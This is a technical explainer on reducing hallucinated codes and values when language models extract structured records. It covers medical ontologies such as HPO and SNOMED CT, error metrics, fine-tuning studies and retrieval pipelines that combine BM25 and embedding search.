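# Grounding language model extraction in reference tables to reduce hallucinated values

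## What is a reference table, and what counts as a hallucinated value?

Information extraction turns a document into a structured record with named fields. Hospitals extract diagnosis codes from clinical notes, financial firms extract accounting tags from annual reports, and manufacturers extract technical properties from datasheets. Large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, can do this from plain instructions. But they sometimes fill a field with a code that does not exist or a number that the document does not support. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

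One remedy is to connect the model to a reference table, a curated list of entries with identifiers and attributes. Software searches the table before the model answers. Grounding here means that the output depends on the retrieved entries and not only on the model's memory. How much this helps depends on the kind of value the field needs and the error to prevent.

### Copied, linked and table-supplied fields

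Consider a one-line clinical note: "BP 142/88, diminished reflexes, eats 200 g of boiled lentils daily." Suppose the schema (the list of fields to fill, with the type and permitted values of each) asks for blood pressure, abnormal findings, and the iron content of any food the patient eats regularly. A correct record would hold:

- Blood pressure: 142/88
- Finding: HP:0001265, "Hyporeflexia"
- Iron in boiled lentils: the figure per 100 g from a food composition database

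Blood pressure is a copied field, which means the model only has to copy the reading from the note without changing it. A reference table adds little here, except perhaps a range of plausible readings.

The finding is a linked field. "Diminished reflexes" is a mention, meaning words in a document that refer to something the table may list. Linking, which many papers call normalisation, means choosing the entry that the mention refers to. Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) point out in *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* that this is a separate job from spotting the mention. A system can be good at one and bad at the other. Linking is trivial when the document uses the table's own wording, but it usually doesn't. Of the 1,820 signs and symptoms that Hier and colleagues took from descriptions of neurogenetic diseases, only 438 had an exact match in the table's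 list of names.

Iron content is a table-supplied field. The note includes a food and an amount but no iron figure, so without a table the number can only come from the model's memory. This field also requires a linking step, because software has to match "boiled lentils" to a row before it can read off the iron. If it picks the row for raw lentils, it will return a real number for the wrong food.

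### What a table row holds

HP:0001265 comes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of the abnormalities that doctors observe in human disease. An ontology is a reference table whose entries also have defined relations to one another, such as "is a kind of". The entry for hyporeflexia looks like this in MedGen, a medical genetics database that NCBI, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, maintains:

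| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | HP:0001265 |
| Preferred name | Hyporeflexia |
| Synonym | Decreased deep tendon reflexes |
| Definition | Reduction of neurologic reflexes such as the knee-jerk reaction |
| Parent entry | Reduced tendon reflexes |
| Attributes | Matching code in another table (SNOMED CT 405946002); diseases with this feature, among them Duchenne muscular dystrophy |

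Synonyms give a search more ways to find the row. Adding them expanded the HPO list that Hier and colleagues used from 17,957 names to 30,234. The definition helps to distinguish between similar terms, which are common. For example, ZB MED's lookup listing, *All terms in HP*, has a separate entry for "Hyporeflexia of lower limbs" (HP:0002600). Not every row has a definition. *The Human Phenotype Ontology project* reported that 65% of the ontology's 10,088 entries had one in 2013.

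Software can use the parent entry to infer general terms from specific ones. *Capturing phenotypes for precision medicine* explains that a patient with a specific HPO term also counts as having every broader term above it, so one code for hyporeflexia also records reduced tendon reflexes. Attributes are everything else that the table's maintainers attach to an entry. They are mostly supplementary in the HPO, but a food composition database exists to provide them, and the iron figure for lentils is an attribute of the lentil row.

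The identifier is the part a language model is most likely to get wrong, because its digits carry almost no meaning. If the model gets one digit wrong, it can assign the patient an unrelated condition. HP:0002600 is reduced reflexes in the legs, HP:0002601 is weakness in the muscles that lift the big toe, and HP:0002608 is celiac disease.

An identifier also has no meaning outside its own table, and even within a table, one word can lead to more than one code. SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with over 400,000 terms, uses code 405946002 for "Decreased tendon reflex", which MedGen pairs with the HPO's hyporeflexia. But another MedGen record, NCBI's *Decreased reflex*, lists "Hyporeflexia" as a name for a different SNOMED CT code, 835279003. Someone who searches for "hyporeflexia" could reasonably arrive at either code.

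### Invented values, wrong entries and unsupported values

"Hallucination" is a loose term. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) define medical hallucination as any instance of a model generating misleading medical content. That definition suits a chatbot that advises patients, but it is too broad to be much use for extraction, where we can identify exactly what a value failed to match.

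An **invented value** is an output that exists nowhere in the required table. For example, every SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit, which software can calculate from the digits before it. Since 405946002 is a real code, 405946003 cannot be one. HPO identifiers have no check digit. Their seven digits allow ten million combinations, but only about 18,000 (fewer than one in 500) name an entry in the list that Hier and colleagues used, so a model can easily produce an identifier that looks right but refers to nothing.

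A real code from the wrong table also counts as a hallucinated value. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three models for SNOMED CT codes and found that GPT-5.2 tended to answer with codes from other vocabularies, such as LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests. For "MCV", the average volume of a red blood cell, it sometimes gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code for that measurement. For the same text, it also gave 33728-7, the LOINC code for the maximum dimension of a tumor.

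A **wrong-entry error** is an output that is a real table entry but not the right one. If the model links "diminished reflexes" to HP:0001347, the record now contains Hyperreflexia, the opposite finding. A reviewer who reads only the names can easily miss errors where the name is right but the identifier is wrong. Hier and colleagues also tested models with no table to consult, and in most errors the name was right or nearly right but the identifier belonged to another concept.

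An **unsupported value** is an output that the source document gives no evidence for, whether or not it is in the table. The note about lentils contains no body temperature, but if the schema requires one, a model may well write 37.0 °C. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), an audit of extraction from computational physics papers, lists this among its failure modes as "default-value schema hallucinations", where the schema requires a value of a certain type and the model inserts a standard one. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for complex extraction, separates this from omission, where the document contains a value and the model misses it. Telling the two apart requires a schema and a scoring method that both accept "empty" as a valid answer.

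These errors overlap, because they correspond to different tests. An output can pass one test and fail another:

| Output | Is it in the required table? | Is it the right entry for the words? | Does the document support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP:0001265 for "diminished reflexes" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The parent entry, "Reduced tendon reflexes", for the same words | Yes | No, too broad | Yes |
| HP:0001250, Seizure, as a present finding, from "no history of seizures" | Yes | Yes | No |
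| LOINC 787-2 for "MCV" in a SNOMED CT field | No | No | Yes, in meaning |

Only the question in the first column has a purely mechanical answer, because a program can check whether a code is in the table without reading the document. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), a benchmark on primary-care codes, draws a similar line between hallucinated codes and valid codes in the wrong context. A membership check cannot catch the second problem.

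Checking the format is an even weaker test. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON (a common text format for records) 99.97% of the time, but got every value right in only 48.6% of records. An error in a well-formed field can't be detected from its appearance because it has the correct type and a plausible value.

### Grounding in the document and grounding in the table

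The third column of that table concerns a different source of truth from the first two. Surveys of hallucination have terms for this difference. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source document, from extrinsic ones, which add something that can't be verified against it but may still be true. They also separate faithfulness, which is whether the output sticks to the input and instructions, from factuality, which is whether it agrees with the real world.

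For a copied field, that makes no difference, because a true statement about blood pressure in general is still an error if it isn't this patient's reading. For a table-supplied field, the user wants an extrinsic addition. The note has to support the food and the amount, and the table has to support the number, so the iron figure shouldn't be marked as unsupported just because the note lacks it. Linked fields need both kinds of grounding. In the seizure example, the table can confirm what HP:0001250 means, but checking whether this patient has had a seizure requires the source document.

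### What a false identifier costs

Specialised fields accept opaque codes because computers can compare them. "Diminished reflexes", "hyporeflexia" and "decreased deep tendon reflexes" describe the same finding, and a shared code lets a program count them together. *The Monarch Initiative in 2019* describes how the HPO's developers intended it to be used. Software takes a patient's set of HPO terms and looks for similar sets among known diseases and other patients, without requiring an exact match. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* applies HPO terms to inpatient records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, using a version of the ontology with over 156,000 annotations.

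An invented code entering such a pipeline would match nothing. At best the software raises an error. At worst it silently drops the finding, and the patient's record matches Duchenne muscular dystrophy slightly less well. A wrong-entry error is probably worse, because the software treats it as evidence. Recording hyperreflexia instead of hyporeflexia removes support from the right diseases and adds it to others, and nothing about the code would cause a later step to reject it. Kim and colleagues warn that wrong dosages, drug interactions or diagnostic criteria can lead directly to life-threatening outcomes.

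### How researchers count errors

Most studies report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the system's outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system found. With $TP$ for correct outputs, $FP$ for incorrect outputs and $FN$ for misses:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a set of notes contains 10 findings, and a system outputs 8 codes, of which 6 are right. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.67. Recall below precision, as here, suggests that the system is missing findings, while the reverse suggests that it is outputting too many codes. The same model can do either, depending on the pipeline. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), GPT-5.4 had 94.8% precision and 86.9% recall on one group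 of tasks under a "global" pipeline, but 60.5% precision and 72.5% recall under a "per-paper" one.

Studies define a miss differently, which affects recall. In the example above, a finding with a wrong code counts as both an incorrect output and a miss. Hier and colleagues count a miss only when the model gives no answer. By their rule, GPT-3.5-Turbo without a table has a recall of 1.00, even though it linked only 51% of terms correctly.

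Micro averaging pools all cases before computing a score, so common entries dominate. Macro averaging computes a score for each entry (or each document) and then takes the mean, so rare entries count as much as common ones. If a system correctly links 81 of 90 mentions of seizure and 2 of 10 mentions of hyporeflexia, its micro-averaged recall is 83/100 = 0.83. Its macro-averaged recall is the mean of 0.90 and 0.20, or 0.55.

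None of these scores isolates invented values, since an invented code and a wrong entry both count as incorrect outputs. The rate of invented values does, and it can be calculated per output or per distinct identifier. Suppose a system outputs 20 codes: one real code 12 times, another real code 4 times, one invented code twice, and two other invented codes once each. The rate is 4/20 = 20% per output and 3/5 = 60% per distinct identifier.

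Born and colleagues report both the share of all outputs that are invented codes, which they call "micro", and the share of distinct identifiers that are invented, which they call "macro" (a slightly unusual use of the terms). When their three models worked without lookup on hospital discharge summaries, the first measure ranged from 11% to 19% and the second from 19% to 55%. The paper's headline range of 20–55% refers to distinct identifiers. It fairly describes how varied the invented codes are, but the lower range is the better guide to how many fields in a record will hold a nonexistent code.

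Counting unsupported values requires a separate check against the document. In the audit of physics papers, 473 of the 475 values in the final dataset had matching text in the source. A low rate of invented values doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a system that answered HP:0001265 to every mention would have a rate of zero.

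## Why do language models invent codes, and can training cure it?

A language model generates codes as it generates other text, by using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to estimate which token probably comes next. It has no stored list of codes. It can sensibly finish "the patient has a tremor in both" even if it has never seen that sentence, because the meaning of the words narrows the options. But the digits of an identifier can't be worked out from the meaning of the term, so a model without a table has to recall the exact sequence for tremor, HP:0001337, or guess.

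### Recalling a code piece by piece

The model doesn't recall the code as a single unit either. Its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, breaks up the digits. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, explain that the tokenizer for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, splits a seven-digit code into groups of three, three and one. HP:0001337 becomes a prefix followed by 000, 133 and 7, and the model has to get each group right in turn:

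$$P(0001337 \mid \text{tremor}) = P(000 \mid \text{tremor}) \times P(133 \mid \text{tremor}, 000) \times P(7 \mid \text{tremor}, 000133)$$

If the model gave these groups probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, the whole code would have a probability of just under 10%.

Language models learn the format of a code far more easily than they learn which code belongs to which term. Every HPO identifier in the training text shows the format, but only a page that prints "tremor" near its code shows that pairing. Some token always has the highest probability, so unless the model declines to answer, it will output a complete, plausible code whether or not it has learned the right one. Born and colleagues found that even in 2026 models, malformed SNOMED CT codes mostly fail on the check digit, the one part that a model would have to calculate.

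*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5, tested in September 2023, gave the right HPO identifier for about 20% of terms. It was right about common conditions such as diabetes mellitus and hypertension. For rarer ones, it sometimes answered that it didn't know the term and sometimes gave a well-formed but wrong identifier. For "Vascular dilatation", it returned the name "Arterial dilation", which isn't in the ontology, and HP:0012824, which is the identifier for "Severity".

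### Copying is much easier

When a number is already on the page, the model only has to copy it. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, tested how well models do this for a pipeline that extracts benchmark results from research papers. Six models extracted results from the same ten papers into JSON, and Ritzert compared their numbers in pairs. Excluding the QM9 dataset, which initially caused problems with units, only 30 of 16,298 comparisons (0.2%) differed by more than rounding. In those 30, models had mixed up experimental settings, method variants, rows or columns.

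All six models could agree because they made the same mistake, but in one table of 26 results that Ritzert checked by hand, every number they extracted was right. However, three of the models skipped nine of the rows, probably because they misclassified variants of a method as side experiments. On ten papers that Ritzert annotated by hand, 99.2% of the results the full pipeline extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of those it should have, largely because it rejected usable results as incompatible. The pipeline reads the papers' LaTeX source, which is clean text, so scanned tables would presumably be harder.

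Producing a code can also become a copying task if the table is in the prompt. *MetaHarmonizer* (2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and 17,638 terms from the Experimental Factor Ontology, a vocabulary for describing biomedical experiments. From memory, the model's top answer was right for 54.9% of queries, and its hallucination rate was 34.5%. With the whole list in the prompt, the hallucination rate fell to 6.0%, but accuracy rose only to 63.7%. This suggests that many of the invented answers were replaced by real but incorrect terms, because the model still had to choose from the list.

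### Which codes models know

If recall depends on having seen a name and its code together, models should do best on the codes that people write down most often. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* by giving four models the names of entries and asking for the identifiers. GPT-4 did best, with correct answers for 37% of the entries they tested from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and 13% of the Gene Ontology (GO), which describes what gene products do and where in the cell they do it. It got 1.3% right for Uberon, an anatomy ontology, and 0.7% for a sample from Wikidata, a general knowledge base.

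They then estimated how many web pages contain both an entry's name and its identifier, and sorted the GO and ICD-10 entries into 50 groups by that number. For GPT-4, the rank correlation between a group's web frequency and its average accuracy was 0.98 for GO and 0.92 for ICD-10, where 1 would mean accuracy rises from each group to the next. Averaging over groups makes a correlation look stronger than it would for single entries. But Pythia-12B, an older model whose developers disclosed its training data, provides some supporting evidence. That data included biomedical papers from PubMed, where only 49 of Uberon's 15,543 identifiers appear, and the model got none of the Uberon identifiers right.

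Most of the wrong answers were real codes for something else. Only 8% of GPT-4's wrong answers for GO and 30% of those for ICD-10 were invented, so a membership check would have missed most of the errors for both.

In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) looked more closely at what makes a code hard to recall. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the identifier of every term in the HPO and in the GO branch that covers the parts of a cell. They counted appearances in PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical papers, and checked whether curators had ever used each HPO term to annotate a disease or each GO term to annotate a protein.

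| | HPO | GO, cell parts |
|---|---|---|
| Terms tested | 18,988 | 4,023 |
| Correct, GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Correct, Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Average count for the term in PubMed Central | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average count for the identifier in PubMed Central | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Terms with no annotations | 40.4% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o scored lower on the HPO than the 20% GPT-3.5 scored in 2023, although GPT-4o is the stronger model. The two tests probably used different mixes of common and rare terms.

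The study compared nine possible predictors of success, including how often the term and the identifier appear in papers, how often curators had used the term in annotations, the length of the name, the pattern of digits in the identifier and the term's position in the hierarchy. The strongest predictors were mostly measures of exposure to the identifier: the number of annotations, whether there were any, and how often the identifier appeared in papers. Name length and depth in the hierarchy mattered little.

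The table supports much the same conclusion without any regression, which is that a model can handle a term very well and still rarely produce the right identifier for it. HPO names are nearly eight times as common in papers as GO names, but GO identifiers are nine times as common as HPO identifiers, and both models did about twice as well on GO.

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi call the unannotated regions "ontology deserts". Models linked only 0.3% of unannotated HPO terms and 0.4% of unannotated GO terms correctly, so a lack of annotations predicts failure almost perfectly. The overall scores imply that models did better on annotated terms but still got most of them wrong, with an accuracy of about 15% for HPO and just under 40% for GO.

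For GPT-4o on the HPO, the regression predicted 95% of outcomes correctly, but always predicting failure would have been right 91% of the time. The regression is much better at ranking terms. Given one term that GPT-4o linked correctly and one that it didn't, the regression would rate the first as more likely to be correct about 95% of the time.

Models did better on HPO identifiers that start with 000, which make up about a third of the ontology. This prefix was a strong predictor despite having no obvious connection to exposure, though its effect was negligible in GO. The study suggests tokenization as an explanation, since the model has less left to recall if 000 is a single token that many identifiers share. Another possibility is that low numbers belong to older entries, which have had longer to appear in print.

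Born and colleagues found almost no relation (a correlation of −0.04) between how common a concept is in hospital notes and how often models invent a code for it. This seems to conflict with the studies above, but those studies found that what matters is how often the identifier itself appears in text. Born and colleagues also measured only invented codes, not wrong-entry errors.

### Training the table into the model

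If models invent codes because they saw the real ones too rarely in training, an obvious remedy is fine-tuning. This continues a model's training on a small, specialised dataset, in this case names paired with identifiers. Three studies have tried it, all with LoRA, which takes less computation than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

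Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on all 17,066 entries in their version of the HPO. One model saw only each entry's standard name, and another also saw half of its synonyms. After 100 passes through the data, they tested both models on wording the models had seen and wording they hadn't. For comparison, they ran some of the same queries through a keyword search of the ontology, which returned the best match sharing at least one word with the query.

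| Input | Trained on names | Trained on names and half the synonyms | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording from the training data | 98.4% | 99.7% | Not tested |
| HPO synonyms not in the training data | 11.2% | 92.7% | Not tested |
| Names with a one-letter typo | 10.2% | 36.1% | 45.0% |
| SNOMED CT's wording | 3.7% | 24.8% | 39.6% |
| Lay terms written by ChatGPT | 4.6% | 23.1% | 26.5% |

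The first row shows that a small model can memorise a whole table. The second shows a limited kind of generalisation. The model correctly linked synonyms it had never seen in training, but it had seen every identifier, usually with several names attached. Accuracy fell to about 25% with SNOMED CT's wording, which suggests that the unseen HPO synonyms closely resembled the ones in the training data.

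The last column shows the main problem with this approach. On wording from outside the HPO, a model that had memorised the table did worse than an ordinary keyword search of the same table. Extra training on misspelled names raised the score on typos to 61.8%, which beats the search, but this required anticipating the kind of error. The models also struggled when the question was phrased differently from the one in training. Their wrong answers were typically off by one or two digits at the end of the code. Neighbouring HPO numbers often belong to related entries, so some of these errors would look plausible.

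Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, ran the harder test on entries absent from the training data. They used the HPO, GO and the gene list of the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which gives every gene both a symbol and a number. The gene for tumor protein p53 has the symbol TP53 and the number HGNC:11998. For each type of code, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 600 pairs, each phrased as five different questions, and withheld another 600 pairs for testing.

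| Code requested | Correct before training | Correct after training, trained pairs | Withheld pairs gained | Withheld pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO identifier | 0.5% | 21.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GO identifier | 1.0% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| HGNC number | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| HGNC gene symbol | 79.5% | 98.8% | 8.2% | 4.3% |

Training on 600 GO pairs did not help the model with the other 600, where it lost about as many correct answers as it gained. This is expected if there is no pattern to learn. Knowing that the cell nucleus is GO:0005634 does not help predict the code for any other part of the cell.

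Gene symbols are different because they often abbreviate the name. Pericharla and colleagues measured this with embeddings, vectors that represent a text so that similar meanings lie close together. For each name $t_i$ and its code $c_i$, they compared the similarity of the true pair with the average similarity of mismatched pairs:

$$\Delta_i = \cos(t_i, c_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{j \neq i} \cos(t_i, c_j)$$

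HPO, GO and HGNC numbers all scored near zero, which means that the model's representations of these codes contain no information about their names. Gene symbols scored modestly higher. However, the average gene symbol appeared in about 9,300 papers and the average HGNC number in one, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of a code's meaning from the effect of its familiarity.

Exposure also affected which pairs the model memorised. Among the trained HPO pairs, the identifiers it learned appeared in 2.5 papers on average, and those it failed to learn appeared in 0.6. For GO, the averages were 15.0 and 3.1. So fine-tuning works worst on rare codes, which are the ones the model most needs help with.

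### Half-known codes

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi looked at why a few withheld codes become correct. Before training Llama 3.1 8B, they asked it for each identifier 50 times, using random sampling so that less probable answers could also appear. For some terms, the model's top answer was wrong but the right identifier came up at least once. They treated these codes as already partly known.

They then trained the model on 800 HPO pairs, and the share it answered correctly rose from 1.1% to 71.9% over 20 passes. It learned the partly known codes in 2.9 passes on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest. A separate experiment trained the model on 401 GO pairs and withheld another 401. The model got 378 of the withheld pairs wrong at the start, and 22 of those (5.8%) became correct at some point. Partly known codes became correct at about 14 times the rate of the others, but the confidence interval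 is wide (5 to 44) because there were so few cases. Training seems to have brought out codes the model had already half learned rather than taught it to work out new ones.

Training also made some correct answers wrong. Of the 44 GO identifiers that the model had right before training, 24 became wrong at some point, and nearly all of these were withheld pairs. The headline figure for withheld pairs, 45 of 401 correct, doesn't seem to subtract these losses, because it equals the 23 that were right at the start plus the 22 gains.

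The two studies of Llama 3.1 8B used very similar settings, including the same learning rate and up to 20 passes, yet one reached 21% on trained HPO pairs and the other 72%. The reason isn't obvious, and neither figure is a safe estimate of what fine-tuning typically achieves. But both studies found a wide gap between trained and withheld identifiers, which matters more for anyone deciding whether to train on only part of a table.

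### What training cannot provide

Training on the whole table avoids the problem of withheld entries until the table grows. The version of the HPO that Wang and colleagues used had about 1,900 fewer entries than the one in the 2025 study of GPT-4o and Llama. A model trained on the older version could produce the code for a new entry only by chance, and it could not detect that the entry was missing. It would have to be retrained, which can be cheap (Pericharla and colleagues paid about $0.65 per run for 600 pairs), but the model needs new tests each time because retraining can make previously correct answers wrong.

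Fine-tuning also can't guarantee that a code exists, because it only makes the right digits more probable. At 98.4% accuracy, a model would still give wrong codes for about 270 of 17,066 names, all in the correct format. The model can't reliably check its own answers, either. When Pericharla and colleagues trained models in the opposite direction, from identifier to name, accuracy on the HPO stayed at zero even for the trained pairs.

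Pericharla and colleagues study fine-tuning to learn how models acquire facts. They don't recommend it as a replacement for lookup, and consider retrieval more reliable for production use. Their results show that models are much better with meaningful names than with arbitrary numbers, which suggests having the model identify the concept in words and software fetch the identifier from the table.

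## How does a system look up values before it answers?

Most lookup systems divide the work along that line: the language model deals with the wording, and ordinary software deals with the identifiers. A linked field usually takes six steps. For "diminished reflexes" in the note from earlier, they look like this:

1. Find the mention. The language model, or a smaller model trained for the job, marks "diminished reflexes" as a finding.
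2. Form a query. In the simplest case, this is just the words of the mention.
3. Retrieve candidates. A retriever searches the table and returns a candidate list, a short list of likely entries. Here it might contain Hyporeflexia, Hyperreflexia and Hyporeflexia of lower limbs.
4. Choose. The model reads the note and the list, and picks one entry or none.
5. Check. Software confirms that the choice is in the table and that the schema permits it.
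6. Write the record. Software copies the identifier and preferred name from the chosen row.

Because of the last step, the model never has to write out a code. It can answer "1", and the software copies HP:0001265 from the first row on the list. Copied fields such as blood pressure skip steps 2 to 4. Table-supplied fields such as iron content need one more step, in which the software copies the number from the chosen row.

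### Searching by words or by meaning

The simplest retriever looks for rows that share words with the query. The usual method is BM25, a scoring formula that gives more weight to words that few rows contain, so "reflexes" counts more than "of". The query "diminished reflexes" shares no words with the preferred name "Hyporeflexia", so BM25 can find that row only if the index also includes its synonym, "Decreased deep tendon reflexes", or its definition.

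In *Bridging Lexical Divergence*, Khondokar, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a mention has no overlap with the name of the right entry. The share was 23% and 24% in two standard biomedical collections, and 43% to 57% in three new collections about livestock traits. Livestock researchers often write "IMF" for intramuscular fat, for example, but none of the ontologies lists the abbreviation. Synonyms also help less with livestock traits, because only 42% to 57% of the entries have any, compared with 85% and 95% in the two biomedical tables.

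An embedding search compares meanings instead. An embedding model turns every row into a vector ahead of time and turns each query into a vector when it arrives. The retriever then returns the rows whose vectors point in the most similar direction to the query's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for a query $\mathbf{q}$ and a row $\mathbf{r}$ is:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

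A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "diminished reflexes" has the vector (3, 4), Hyporeflexia has (4, 3) and Celiac disease has (4, −3). All three have length 5. The similarity to Hyporeflexia is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the similarity to Celiac disease is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so Hyporeflexia ranks higher even though it shares no words with the query.

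This method's weakness is that terms can have close vectors without being equivalent. For example, hyperreflexia means the opposite of hyporeflexia but occurs in much the same kinds of sentence, so its vector may be nearly as close to the query.

Whether BM25 or embedding search works better depends on the table and the documents. In *LELA*, Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) linked descriptions of job skills to ESCO, a European taxonomy of skills and occupations. A BM25 search that returned 200 candidates per mention included the right entry 80.8% of the time, while an embedding search that returned only 64 included it 95.6% of the time. But BM25 did better than embeddings in *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026), which concerns searches of patients' records. This may be because clinicians use technical words more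 consistently than people who describe job skills.

Many systems run both methods because each misses things the other finds. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) tested this combination on chat histories, not a reference table. BM25 found 85.9% of the relevant passages in its top 200 results, and embeddings found 88.8%. The two lists together contained 94.1%.

The system then has to merge the lists. BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so a common solution, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each row's position in the two lists. The clinical notes study used this version for a candidate $c$:

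$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{0.30}{60 + \text{rank}_{\text{embedding}}(c)} + \frac{0.70}{60 + \text{rank}_{\text{BM25}}(c)}$$

A candidate that BM25 ranks 1st and embeddings rank 20th scores 0.01523, slightly less than the 0.01538 for a candidate that both methods rank 5th. The weights favour BM25 because it performed better on those records, so another table would need its own weights.

Merging doesn't always help. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) tested whether software could suggest the right SNOMED CT codes from the surrounding clinical text alone. TF-IDF, a word-matching method related to BM25 but simpler, found 33.4% of the right codes in its top ten, and a hybrid found 32.0%. The embeddings came from a decades-old technique, so this isn't much evidence against modern hybrids. A more useful finding is that 9.7% of the right answers couldn't be retrieved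 at all, because the system searched examples from training notes instead of SNOMED CT itself.

### What to search for

The retriever doesn't have to search for the exact words in the document. A language model can rewrite them first:

| Query | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mention | diminished reflexes | The table uses different words |
| Generated definition | A weaker than normal muscle response when a doctor taps a tendon | The definition fits a neighbouring entry just as well |
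| Generated first guess | Hyporeflexia | A wrong guess retrieves entries for the wrong concept |

The raw mention takes no extra work to produce and can't introduce a mistake, but it may be too short to search with, since "MCV" or "cold" could mean several things. Adding some of the surrounding sentence helps, but it also brings in words unrelated to the entry.

*Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes an interpretation of each mention in its context. The retriever then searches twice, once with the original text and once with the interpretation, and the system keeps candidates from both searches. A bad interpretation can therefore add irrelevant candidates but can't remove those found with the original text.

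Developers can also apply the same idea to the table, which takes one pass through the rows instead of a model call for every mention. *GenOM* (2025) describes a system that prompts a language model to write a definition for each medical entry from its name, synonyms and parent entries. This is most useful for sparse rows, since a name alone gives an embedding model little information.

Text generated for one entry can easily describe a neighbouring entry instead. Khondokar and colleagues had a language model write extra aliases for entries, then filtered them by cosine similarity. They discarded an alias if it was closer to a parent, child or sibling entry than to its own entry, or if its similarity to that entry's name was below 0.9. They used the remaining aliases to train their retriever, and the gains were largest for mentions that shared no words with the entry's name.

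A system can have the model name an item first and then use that name to look up the code, because language models are much better at producing names than codes. Sarvari (2025), in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, tested this on 958 hospital admissions. In one setup, GPT-4.1 wrote ICD-10 codes directly. In the other, it named the diagnoses in words, and an embedding search returned the ten closest ICD-10 codes for each. The second setup can't produce a nonexistent code, because every code comes from the table.

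The search raised average recall only slightly for full codes, from 18.0% to 20.6%, and made no significant difference for the broader categories above them (34.1% without the search and 33.6% with it). Both setups also produced very large numbers of codes. The search returned 136,920 for admissions with a total of 8,576 billed codes, which implies that only about 1% matched. Sarvari didn't report precision, arguing that hospitals often leave valid diagnoses off the bill. The records also lacked clinical notes, which limits what any method could find. Even so, the system returned ten codes per diagnosis and had no step for choosing among them, so its output was only a list of candidates.

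A wrong guess at a search term does less damage in an embedding search than in an exact search. Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, note that ChatGPT sometimes put nonexistent subject headings into queries for medical literature. An exact search for such a heading finds nothing, but an embedding search for a made-up term such as "Arterial dilation" would still return the closest real entries.

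### How errors multiply

A linked field is right only if three things happen: the system finds the mention, the right entry makes it onto the candidate list, and the model chooses it. The overall accuracy is the product of the three rates, each measured on the cases that got through the previous stage:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{mention found}) \times P(\text{right entry among candidates}) \times P(\text{right entry chosen})$$

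With rates of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the result is 0.684. A system whose three parts all sound reasonably good gets nearly a third of findings wrong. For 1,000 findings, the losses look like this:

| Stage | Success rate | Findings lost | Overall accuracy if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the mention | 0.90 | 100 | 0.76 |
| Retrieve the right entry | 0.80 | 180 | 0.86 |
| Choose the right entry | 0.95 | 36 | 0.72 |

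In this example, a better retriever would help most. A perfect language model at the choosing stage would add less than four percentage points. The weakest stage generally has the most room to improve, so it's worth measuring each stage separately before paying for a larger model.

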